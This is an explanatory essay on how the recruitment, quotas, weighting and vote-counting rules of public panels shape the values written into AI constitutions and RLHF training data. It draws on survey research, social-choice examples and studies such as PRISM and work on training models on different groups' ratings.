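# How the Design of Representative Panels Changes the Values Chosen for AI Systems

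## What a value specification is and what the design of a panel decides

A value specification sets out how an AI system should behave, in a form its developer can use for training. It can be a written statement, such as a constitution or a model spec, or a large set of human ratings. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, maintains the Model Spec. Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" in September 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

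Company staff usually decide what goes into a specification. Some developers and researchers have also consulted the public. They recruit a panel, a group of people who give their views on what the specification should contain, and turn the answers into principles or training data. Two panels from the same population can produce different specifications, and part of the difference may come from decisions the organisers made before anyone answered a question.

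### How a specification reaches a model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes Constitutional AI, the technique behind most talk of AI constitutions. The developer gives a language model a prompt, draws a principle from the constitution and has the model revise its answer to fit. After several rounds, each with another principle, the developer adds the final answer to the training set. A feedback model then receives a prompt, two candidate answers and some of the principles, and assigns each answer a probability. The developer uses these probabilities to train a reward model, a network that gives answers a numerical score, and then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. Anthropic now uses its constitution more widely, and has Claude generate practice conversations and rankings of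 responses from it. The trained model may still depart from the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training can lag behind revisions of the document and that real use creates situations no training covered.

With human ratings, nobody has to write the values down in a document. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer collects many such picks, fits a reward model that predicts them, and trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process also hides disagreement among the raters. If sixty raters in a hundred prefer the franker answer, the reward model scores frankness higher, and the other forty only make the gap between the scores somewhat smaller.

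In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) say the main advantage of a constitution is that people can read it, cite it and argue with it, whereas ratings leave the values unstated and carry the biases of whoever supplied them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise holds that a written text makes democratic debate about a model's values easier. The two forms can be combined, as in OpenAI's public survey, which began with people's rankings of answers and led to changes in the written Model Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). But a skewed panel is harder to notice when it produces ratings instead of written rules, because ratings contain no statement for an outsider to object to.

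### Why a developer might ask the public

The simplest reason is that very few people make these decisions now. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, objects that the people who write AI constitutions are mostly laboratory employees, whose views and experience do not represent the United States, let alone users worldwide. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its constitution. The Harvard Gazette reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it was not meant to show what the public wants.

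Conitzer and colleagues also argue that wider input should make the system fairer to the people it affects and make the specification less likely to overlook something important. People may also accept the system more readily if they had a part in it. These aims can call for different panels. On one reading, fairness suggests giving groups seats in proportion to their population. A panel designed mainly to avoid overlooking something important might give a small group far more seats than its share of the population, because the first member of a small group is more likely to raise something new than the tenth member of a large one.

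A developer can also consult a panel without giving it control over the decision. Beltoft and colleagues take this distinction from the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, whose "ladder" of participation runs from exercises staged to make existing decisions look legitimate, through non-binding consultation, to real control by citizens. They want every proposal to state which rung it occupies. The design of a panel matters in proportion to how much of its answer the developer keeps, so even a perfectly representative panel has little effect if the developer is free to ignore it.

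Frazier also records a more basic doubt, that many contested questions may have no single right set of values to vote on, and that a better goal may be a model that can represent a range of reasonable positions. That goal would change the panel's task but not remove it, because somebody would still have to decide which positions count as reasonable.

### Four choices

Beltoft and colleagues point out that the designers of a participatory procedure make value-laden choices before any participant speaks, without authorisation from any earlier democratic process. Four of these choices concern the panel itself: who is selected, who discusses with whom, whose votes count as a unit, and how the organisers combine the units. In *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, Flanigan and Volić (2026) similarly treat selecting a citizens' assembly, splitting it into discussion groups and aggregating its judgements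 as separate mathematical problems.

Selection starts from a constituency, the set of people that a panel, or part of it, represents. For an AI system, this could be the users of one product, the residents of one country or everyone the system affects, though the last group has no obvious boundary. Since organisers can rarely ask the whole constituency, they draw a smaller group from it, perhaps by lottery or with quotas that reserve seats for people with a given trait.

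A joint panel is drawn from the whole population, and its members answer or deliberate together. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Frazier proposes a joint panel in the form of a representative council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would choose three AI constitutions. Federal contracts would go only to models that follow one of them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a method for turning public votes into a constitution and training a model on it, also used a joint panel. Separate panels are each drawn from one group and answer or deliberate on their own, as in STELA, a project that gathered views on AI behaviour from several communities separately. Some panels, joint or separate, consist of raters who work alone and never discuss anything, so they have no chance to persuade one another.

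Organisers also choose whether to count support by participant or by group. A pooled vote gives every participant equal weight, whatever their group. Alternatively, organisers can calculate the level of support within each group and give each group equal weight, so that a group of thirty counts as much as a group of seventy.

The organisers then have to combine the units into one result. They might add up votes, average the groups' shares, multiply them or use only the lowest one. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the last method, so with two opposing groups, a statement's score is the lower of their two levels of support. More rules are possible if participants rank options instead of approving them. Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters and four candidates. Five voters rank them B, D, A, C. Four rank them C, A, B, D. The other two rank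 A first and C second, and differ only on the order of B and D. Candidate A beats every rival head to head. B wins under the Borda count, which here gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. C wins if the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes is eliminated each round and those votes pass to the next choice. The same problem arises with ratings because, as Conitzer and colleagues note, some standard approaches to RLHF implicitly use the Borda count.

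Organisers can also keep differing views separate. They could build a separate system for each group, or mark a provision as contested and print the minority's wording beside the majority's, as Beltoft and colleagues propose.

An invented example shows that the choices are independent of one another. Seventy urban and thirty rural residents consider two rules for a chatbot. When a user asks a moral question, the candour rule has the chatbot give its own opinion, while the balance rule has it lay out the main views and leave the judgement to the user. Members mark each rule they could accept, and the specification can include only one.

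| | Candour rule | Balance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Urban members who accept it (of 70) | 63 (90%) | 42 (60%) |
| Rural members who accept it (of 30) | 6 (20%) | 21 (70%) |
| Pooled vote (of 100) | 69 | 63 |
| Lower of the two groups' shares | 20% | 60% |

The candour rule wins if the votes are pooled, and the balance rule wins if each rule is judged by its share of support in the group that favours it less. The table would be the same whether all hundred people met together or the urban and rural members met separately, as long as the discussion changed nobody's mind. Organisers can therefore count a joint panel's votes by group and adopt the balance rule, or pool the votes of two separate panels and adopt the candour rule. Readers who know only that the panels were separate can't tell how organisers counted the votes.

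An organiser controls more than these four choices, including the questions put to the panel. This matters because even a perfectly balanced panel can only approve rules that someone has put to it. On Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements, the convener supplies the opening statements and decides which of the participants' own statements to let in. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) counts those decisions among the things that shape the result.

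### Groups by trait and groups by opinion

"Group" has two meanings in this field. A demographic group is made up of people the organisers class together before the process by a trait such as gender, ethnicity or country. An opinion group is made up of people who vote or answer alike, either in an earlier survey or during the process.

Polis forms groups of this second sort. Participants mark statements with agree, disagree or pass, and the software clusters people whose votes are similar. It reports between two and five groups, a limit its developers chose, as Gelauff explains. The software also builds each new clustering on the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the published groups from the votes alone. An opinion group is thus partly a product of software settings. Demographic categories such as "rural" also have arbitrary boundaries, but the organisers set them before the votes come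 in, and anyone can see where they are.

Most proposals for separate panels group people by demographic traits or, more broadly, by social position. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, propose that people with little political power should confer among themselves as one step in a wider public process. Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael (2016), in *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity*, develop the idea and advise organisers not to group people by the decision they already favour. They draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who holds that people who share a social position start reasoning from a common place but may reach different conclusions. Her example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African-American newspaper whose opinion pages ranged from libertarian to socialist.

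Most experiments on separate discussion instead group people by opinion. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) assembled groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and in mostly conservative Colorado Springs, and had each group discuss the same political issues. They chose the two cities to find like-minded people to study.

The word "enclave" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced "enclave deliberation" for talk among like-minded people, while Abdullah and colleagues use "enclave" for people who share a social position. An experiment on like-minded groups applies to a demographic panel only to the extent that the panel's members agree on the question before they start. The thirty rural residents in the example are fairly like-minded about the candour rule, which 80% of them reject, but less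 so about the balance rule, on which they split 70 to 30. The same panel can therefore resemble the experimental groups more on one question than on another. Organisers can find out how far members agree on each question by asking them beforehand.

### Three ways for the result to change

Suppose the organisers replace a joint panel with separate panels, and the balance rule now wins where the candour rule won before. Given the numbers above, any of three different effects could have caused the change, so the organisers cannot assume that the separate discussions did.

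One is a different sample. An organiser who sets up two panels may well give each fifty seats. If urban and rural members keep the views in the table and their votes are still pooled, the candour rule now gets 55 votes (45 urban and 10 rural) and the balance rule gets 65 (30 urban and 35 rural).

Another is a change of mind during discussion. On the panel with seventy urban and thirty rural seats, if seven urban members stop accepting the candour rule and no other votes change, the rule falls to 62 votes and loses by one.

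The remaining effect is a different counting rule, with the same people and the same opinions. That is the last line of the table.

Changing the sample can have the same effect as changing the counting rule. The 55% and 65% from the panel with equal seats equal the averages of the two groups' shares in the original panel. Organisers can therefore give groups equal weight by giving them equal seats, and a reader who checks only that every vote counted equally will miss it.

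Organisers choose panel members to represent a constituency, then ask them to learn and reconsider. As Karpowitz and colleagues observe, members who change their minds may no longer hold the views that justified their seats. Members of Frazier's proposed council would spend three months in briefings on AI before their term began, and would presumably end up knowing far more about it than the public they were meant to resemble. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the developer wants to know what people think now or what they would think after some study. The same panel can't answer both questions cleanly unless the organisers record members' opinions before and after the briefings.

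Organisers who split the panel, equalise the seats and introduce a new score all at once cannot tell from the outcome which change produced it. They can isolate the effect of the counting rule by counting the same ballots under two rules, which takes almost no extra work if they kept each ballot with its group label. To isolate the effect of discussion on people's views, they need to question the same people before and after it, along with similar people who did not discuss. To isolate the effect of the sample, they can put the same questions to a differently composed panel, without discussion and under the same counting rule.

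## Choosing who sits on the panel

Organisers usually choose a panel in six steps. They define the constituency, find a list or pool to recruit from, send invitations, screen the replies, fill quotas and weight the panel's answers. People drop out at every step, mostly not at random.

### Finding people to recruit

Defining the constituency already leaves some people out. If a developer consults only the users of its chatbot, a job applicant whose CV the chatbot ranks cannot get a seat unless she uses it too. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider constituency for decisions about data, made up of everyone the data processing affects. In one of its scenarios, a panel decides whether a company may train generative AI on people's data. This is a proposed design, which the researchers have not tried out. The constituency would include people who have never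 used the product, and it's hard to see where a list of them would come from.

The adults of one country are easier to find, because organisers can draw home addresses or phone numbers at random. This is expensive, especially when they want to reach a small part of the population. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* describes cheaper sources of participants and the people they miss.

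| Where organisers recruit | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|
| Commercial lists based on surnames and consumer records | People who changed their surname; younger and poorer people with little credit history |
| Online panels that anyone can join | People who are rarely online or don't speak English |
| Membership lists of churches or community groups | Non-members, whose views may differ from the organisation's |
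| Referrals from earlier participants | People with few ties to others in their group |

In Pew Research Center's 2022–23 survey of Asian Americans, 24% of the respondents found through surname lists were born in the United States, compared with 31% of those found by random sampling and 30% of all Asian American adults. In a 2021 experiment, Pew checked three opt-in online samples and three random ones against official statistics on 25 measures. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points and the random ones by 2.3. For Hispanic adults, the errors were 10.9 and 3.7 points. Some of the error in opt-in samples comes from people who lie to get paid. One research team looking for army veterans found that over 80% of its opt-in respondents had misrepresented their credentials.

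Those errors concern facts that researchers can check against a government survey. There are no official statistics on what people want from a chatbot, so an organiser who recruits this way for a value specification won't know how large the error is.

Panels on AI often recruit online, which can skew their answers. In 2023 OpenAI awarded $100,000 grants to ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that the optimists tended to approve more of how AI models behave. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people on the other side of the digital divide. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, also had trouble transcribing its online and in-person focus groups, because speech-recognition software performed poorly in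 Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Speech tools have changed since then, but better transcription doesn't help organisers find people who are offline.

### Invitations and screening

For a citizens' assembly, organisers typically invite thousands of randomly chosen people and pick the panel from those who volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues put the usual response rate at 2 to 5% in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). Some groups, such as university graduates, accept more often, so they are overrepresented among the volunteers.

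At those rates, a panel of 1,000 takes 20,000 to 50,000 invitations. Suppose the developer wants to hear more from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If its members reply as often as everyone else, about 50 of them will be among the 1,000. To get 250 from a list that doesn't show who belongs to the group, the developer would need 100,000 to 250,000 invitations. Organisers can cut this number by sending more letters to neighbourhoods where many members live, but they then hear less from members who live elsewhere.

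Money and practical help bring in some people who would otherwise decline. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* describes a citizens' jury in Alberta on funding drugs for very rare diseases. The organisers wrote to 3,000 people from a postal database, offered CAD 400 and paid for accommodation for those who had to travel. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* also mentions compensation for lost income and for the care of children and elderly relatives, but concludes that selection still favours people who are interested and have the time. For an AI panel, the bias towards interested people is more worrying than the bias towards those with time, because people who volunteer to spend days discussing AI probably have stronger views on it than those who ignore the invitation.

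Organisers then screen the volunteers and sometimes remove the people with most at stake. The Alberta jury excluded anyone who worked in health care or belonged to a patient organisation. A forum on the use of genomic information, reported in *Citizens' conceptions of the genome*, narrowed 492 volunteers to 160 and then to 32, and excluded both genomics professionals and people with severe genetic disease. The Alberta organisers wanted ordinary citizens because organised interests have other ways to be heard and ordinary citizens might not. But people with a severe genetic disease are not an organised interest, and they know things about the subject that the other members don't. An AI panel that excluded everyone with a professional interest in AI might likewise lose the illustrators and translators whose work AI is replacing. Organisers who want a panel of ordinary citizens can still invite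 such people as witnesses.

### Filling the quotas

Quotas correct for imbalances in the pool of volunteers on the traits they cover. Say 200 people volunteer, 120 of them graduates, in a country where 40% of adults are graduates. A panel of 40 should then have 16 graduates and 24 others, so each graduate in the pool has a 13% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 30% chance. Quotas therefore conflict with another ideal of selection by lottery, that everyone should have the same chance.

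When a panel has several quotas, volunteers' chances of selection can become extremely unequal. Flanigan and colleagues examined a British pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. The average chance was 6.4%, but the selection software then in use gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. Volunteers with several over-represented traits had the lowest chances. The software picked members one at a time and tried only to avoid breaking a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues wrote a replacement, LEXIMIN, which sets up a lottery among complete panels that meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same pool, it raised the minimum chance to 2.6%.

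This makes the draw fairer among volunteers, but it can't correct for differences between them and the people who never volunteered. For example, the non-graduates who replied may be keener on AI than other non-graduates. If so, a panel with the right number of non-graduates will still be too keen on AI.

### Extra seats and weights

A panel can be large enough to represent the whole population and still say very little about a small group. Take the 50 members of the 5% group on the panel of 1,000, and suppose 60% of them agree with a proposed rule. If they are a random sample of their group, the 95% margin of error is

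$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points either way. The group's true level of support could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the organisers can't even be confident that a majority agrees. With 250 members the margin falls to about 6 points, and they can.

Giving a group more seats than its population share is called oversampling, and pollsters do it routinely. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a 2016 survey in which 543 of the 2,245 respondents (24%) were Hispanic, compared with 15% of the population. For national results, the pollsters gave each Hispanic respondent a smaller weight, so that together they counted for their population share.

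In the example, 250 people stand for 5% of the population, so each gets a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The other 750 stand for 95% and get 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. Unequal weights make the overall result less precise, because it now depends more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{250 \times 0.2^2 + 750 \times 1.267^2} \approx 824$$

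So the panel of 1,000 is about as informative on national opinion as an unweighted panel of 824. At 60% agreement, this widens the whole panel's margin of error only from 3.0 to 3.3 points, which seems worthwhile because the group's own margin shrinks by more than half.

After weighting, the group again has 5% of the influence on a pooled vote. The extra seats help the organisers learn its views more precisely, but they must still decide separately whether those views should count for more. One of OpenAI's grant teams, Collective Dialogues, faced this problem with a group defined by its opinion. Every session included a few people who felt strongly that an AI assistant should never be restricted from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced results they strongly disliked, and measuring their views more precisely would not have changed those results.

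Adding seats also doesn't correct a biased source. If the 250 come from an opt-in panel with errors like those Pew found for Hispanic adults, the calculated margin of 6 points will greatly understate the likely error. Weighting the whole panel to national figures doesn't make each group within it representative either. In a very large US election survey cited in Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, 13.5% of the crime victims were Black, compared with 26% in FBI data.

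Developers who train on human ratings can also choose between quotas and weights. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared the two using 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. They set quotas for seven traits to match US adults, and the largest panel they could fill had 145 members, which excluded about nine in ten raters. They then fine-tuned copies of a language model on everyone's ratings, on the panel's ratings alone, and on everyone's ratings weighted by each rater's chance of being on the panel. An AI judge ranked the models' answers against the constitution from Collective Constitutional AI, which came from a broadly representative sample of Americans. The panel-trained model beat the model trained on everyone's unweighted ratings in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model beat it in only 52.0%.

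That result is probably not a clear win for quotas. Sana and colleagues also prove that the weighted training objective is exactly the average of the panel objective over all the panels their lottery could have drawn, so both methods aim at the same mix of people. The difference between them must come from something else, such as luck in the single panel they drew, or the way a model learns from a smaller set of ratings repeated more often. They ruled out differences in how much each model changed, because the order stayed the same when they shortened training so that no model changed more than the others. Settling the matter would take several panels from the same lottery. Also, the panel matched American adults on traits such as age and religion, but only 56 of its 145 members were US raters.

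### Which traits to balance

Quotas and weights work only on traits that the organisers chose to measure, which are usually demographic. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK who they thought would represent them, and found that shared attitudes mattered more than shared demographic traits.

They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented profiles whose features vary at random. In the first survey, 1,151 respondents saw pairs of possible assembly members and picked the one who would better represent them, "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns". Each profile listed gender, age group, type of area, ethnicity, disability status, level of education and region. Respondents judged five pairs for an assembly on general issues, with political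 party added to the profiles, and five for an assembly on climate change, with level of concern about the climate added instead. In a second survey, 576 other people judged ten pairs for a climate assembly, with profiles that included both party and climate concern. A candidate generally had an even chance of matching the respondent on each trait, independently of the other traits. The researchers could therefore measure how much less often people chose a candidate who differed from them on one trait, averaging over the other traits.

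Party had by far the largest effect in the general assembly. In the climate assembly, climate concern had the largest effect when party was hidden. When both were shown, party came first and concern second, ahead of every demographic trait. To gauge the size of these effects, Kalayci and colleagues trained a simple model on some respondents' choices in the second survey and used it to predict other respondents' choices. With demographic traits alone, the model was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding party raised this to 65.5%, adding concern instead raised it to 64.6%, and adding both raised it to 68.7%.

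Demographic traits still mattered, and they mattered a good deal to some people. In the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 chose candidates from other age groups 21 points less often than candidates from their own. Women chose male candidates about 12 points less often than female candidates, while the equivalent gap among men was 5 points. The researchers treat these subgroup figures as exploratory.

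These findings don't justify dropping demographic quotas. Respondents judged individuals, not whole panels, and the phrase "and concerns" in the question may have led them to give more weight to attitudes. A person can want a representative who shares her politics and also want the panel to include disabled people. One respondent wrote that ethnicity, gender and disability mattered less for their own representation than for making sure those groups had someone on the panel.

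Kalayci and colleagues tested whether demographic and party quotas also give a panel a representative mix of attitudes. From their first group of 1,151 respondents, they drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four rules, then measured how far each panel's mix of climate concern was from the whole group's. Their measure, total variation distance, is the share of seats that would have to go to people with a different level of concern to make the two mixes match.

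| How they drew the panel | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.39% | 3.8 |
| With demographic quotas | 9.45% | 3.8 |
| With demographic and party quotas | 9.10% | 3.6 |
| With quotas for climate concern as well | 3.53% | 1.4 |

Party quotas helped little, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated in this sample, because supporters of the same party differed in how concerned they were. Of the 355 Labour supporters, 159 were very concerned about the climate and 158 were fairly concerned. A quota can guarantee the number of Labour seats, but each seat is about equally likely to go to a very concerned supporter as to a fairly concerned one.

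An important limit of the test is that its panels came from the same 1,151 people who served as the standard, so a random draw was already right on average and quotas could only reduce chance error. A real pool of volunteers may be skewed from the start. Demographic quotas might correct part of that skew, for example if graduates are both more likely to volunteer and more worried about the climate. The experiment didn't measure how much quotas would correct, but it gives good reason not to assume that they do so automatically.

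For an AI value specification, the closest equivalent would be a quota for concern about AI, or for trust in it. Nobody has repeated the experiment with those attitudes, but the reasoning about Labour seats should hold wherever people with the same traits disagree. Setting the quota would be harder, because a census gives the share of women or pensioners but not of people who distrust chatbots. Organisers would need a good random survey first.

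Organisers who set a quota on attitudes would also need those attitudes to be stable. Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. OpenAI concluded that a process should either identify values that are harder to change or run often enough to detect changes in views. Its summary doesn't distinguish between people changing their minds and teams asking different people on different days, and the finding dates from a year when chatbots were new to most people. Still, organisers could ask volunteers about their attitudes twice, some weeks apart, before relying on the answers.

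### AI stand-ins for people who are absent

When organisers cannot get some people onto a panel, AI might supply their views. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a trial of this in a three-day assembly of 19 students on how their university should become more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and no staff took part, so many views were missing. A tool transcribed each small group's conversation and had the language model GPT-4o invent three people whom the university's policies might affect. It then wrote out what each person would object to or find missing, and what they might ask the experts. Several personas were owners of small local businesses who worried about costs.

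The students rated the tool highly for starting discussion of missing viewpoints and less highly for its questions, which some found too general. Two groups put a version of the small-business questions on their list for the experts, though most of the generated questions went unused. Students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, and Fulay and Roy had no comparison group. Nobody asked real business owners or university staff whether the personas' views resembled their own, which is a more serious gap for anyone writing a value specification. Language models tend to predict minority opinions less well than majority ones, so personas may be least reliable for the groups that organisers find hardest to recruit. One student feared that the tool would become a "poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

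In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview real people and then represent them. Each of 746 Americans went through three processes in random order, and each process produced a policy dividing a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and took part on their behalf. In the last, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy by itself.

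People liked taking part themselves best, then having an agent, then the single AI. Agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person on a satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. When participants compared the three options directly on a ten-point scale, the average ratings were 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1, so agents closed only a little over half the gap by that measure. Participants also changed their own budgets slightly more when they joined the discussion, by an average of 15.4 points compared with 13.9 when they had an agent.

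Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of discussions among agents representing simulated people and compared the final budget with what each person had wanted. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers, and also if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four rival models. In a follow-up with only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes if an agent had represented them in that group than if they had played no part in it. Switching from the most to the least cooperative instruction added about 3 points, roughly half the effect of being represented. A panel could give every member one agent and still give more power to those who know how to instruct it, unless the organisers set the same instructions for everyone.

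The simulated people also agreed too easily. When they wrote policies in ordinary prose, they reached agreement by the earliest round at which a discussion could end, every time, so the researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. This is a drawback when writing value specifications, which are mostly prose.

Agents that interview people before representing them could help those who can spare twenty minutes but not a weekend, though they can't represent anyone the organisers failed to reach. All 746 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, so the people OpenAI's grant teams had struggled to find in 2023 were largely missing from this study too.

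## How far the make-up of a panel changes the values it asks for

Leaving people out of a panel changes the specification only if they would have asked for something different. The most direct way to test this is to train the same model twice, each time on a different group's ratings, and compare the results.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people from the United States and Germany on Prolific for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person read five exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot's answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

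All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The answers came from a small open model without safety training. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality, so the raters probably saw a wider range of answers than a commercial chatbot would give.

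The researchers then compared liberals with conservatives, White raters with Black raters, and women with men. In each comparison they took the same number of ratings from both groups and trained one copy of a model on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better-rated and worse-rated answers without a separate reward model. They repeated this with seven open models and averaged the results. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to score the trained models' answers for toxicity, anywhere from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

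| Whose ratings trained the model | What the AI judge scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters, compared with Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Each answer gets either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means the model trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The difference in toxicity is 3.5% of the scale's length. All three differences are statistically significant.

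They are also fairly small compared with the effects of some technical choices in the same study. When Ali and colleagues trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, toxicity fell by 0.242 if they kept every rating and by 0.158 if they replaced the ratings of each answer with the majority rating. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Switching from a five-point scale to a yes-or-no scale made the fall 0.044 smaller. On this evidence, an organiser who recruits a balanced panel and then discards its disagreements could change the model more than one who recruits only men.

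Ali and colleagues also report survey differences that look much larger. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, from a regression that holds the other traits constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50% of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds are 1 to 1. Men's odds are then 0.82 to 1, which means that 45% of them agree. In the same way, if 50% of White participants find an answer emotionally aware, 59% of otherwise similar Black participants do. For conservatives compared with liberals the odds are 27% higher, or 56% against 50%. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% here, which is the figure for sensitivity.)

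Oddly, conservative and Black participants gave the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous raters approve of more mediocre answers, so the model has less to learn from. Another is that the judge, GPT-4o mini, may have a standard for emotional awareness closer to that of the liberal or White raters. Models trained on those raters' ratings would then score higher without being any better by the other groups' standards. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether conservative or Black raters would have agreed with it. The study is good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence about which of them is more emotionally aware.

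### Disagreement inside each group

A difference between two groups' averages can hide a lot of disagreement within each group. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much raters disagree about the same answer, and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree if the ratings were shuffled at random among the answers. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they rate at random. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White raters, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black raters. So two women rating the same answer disagreed 62% as much as they would have if the ratings had been shuffled. The organisers of a panel with one seat for each group would learn very little about any of the groups.

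Few organisers would recruit only liberals, but many could end up with 60% liberals when they wanted 50%. If the effect on the model is proportional to the liberals' share of the ratings, that imbalance would raise emotional awareness by a tenth of 0.049, or about one extra answer in two hundred.

A small change in support can decide whether a written specification includes a rule, because a rule is either in it or not. Suppose the organisers adopt any rule that more than half the panel accepts, and that 54% of women and 49% of men accept a certain rule. A panel with equal numbers of women and men would adopt it with 51.5% support, but an all-male panel would reject it. A rule with 70% support would still pass after the same 2.5-point drop. The make-up of the panel therefore matters most for rules that divide people almost evenly, which are likely to be the ones people argue about.

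The researchers picked comparisons where their survey had already shown a difference, and they found no significant effect when they tested the same models on the other quality. The training figures therefore describe cases where one would expect groups to differ, and all of them concern gender. A specification for a coding assistant might show much smaller gaps.

The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so each side of the comparison by ethnicity had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Training seven models shows that the result doesn't depend on one model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. A different 138 Black raters might have produced a larger gap or none.

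### Letting a sample choose for everyone

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, dealt with this problem by drawing many panels instead of one. Sana and colleagues later used the dataset to compare quotas with weights. For PRISM, 1,500 people born in 75 countries had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to spend some conversations on their values or on something controversial. Up to four models replied at the start of each conversation, and the participant rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

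Those models are now far out of date, but the experiment studied the people choosing them. The United States part of the experiment went as follows.

1. Start with about 300 participants who roughly match the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity.
2. Draw some of them at random to act as the panel. The model with the highest average rating from these people wins.
3. Suppose that everyone has to use the winning model, and measure how well it suits a chosen population, such as all the participants or only those who aren't White. One measure is the model's average rating from that population. Another is how often they preferred it to the other models in the opening turn.
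4. Repeat the draw many times, to see how good or bad the outcome can be.

Kirk and colleagues tried panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and larger panels did better. For any target level of satisfaction, a larger panel was at least as likely to reach it as a smaller one (first-order stochastic dominance). This is expected, because the average participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models. A panel of ten would have about seven people's ratings of each model, and two eccentric ratings could put a mediocre model on top.

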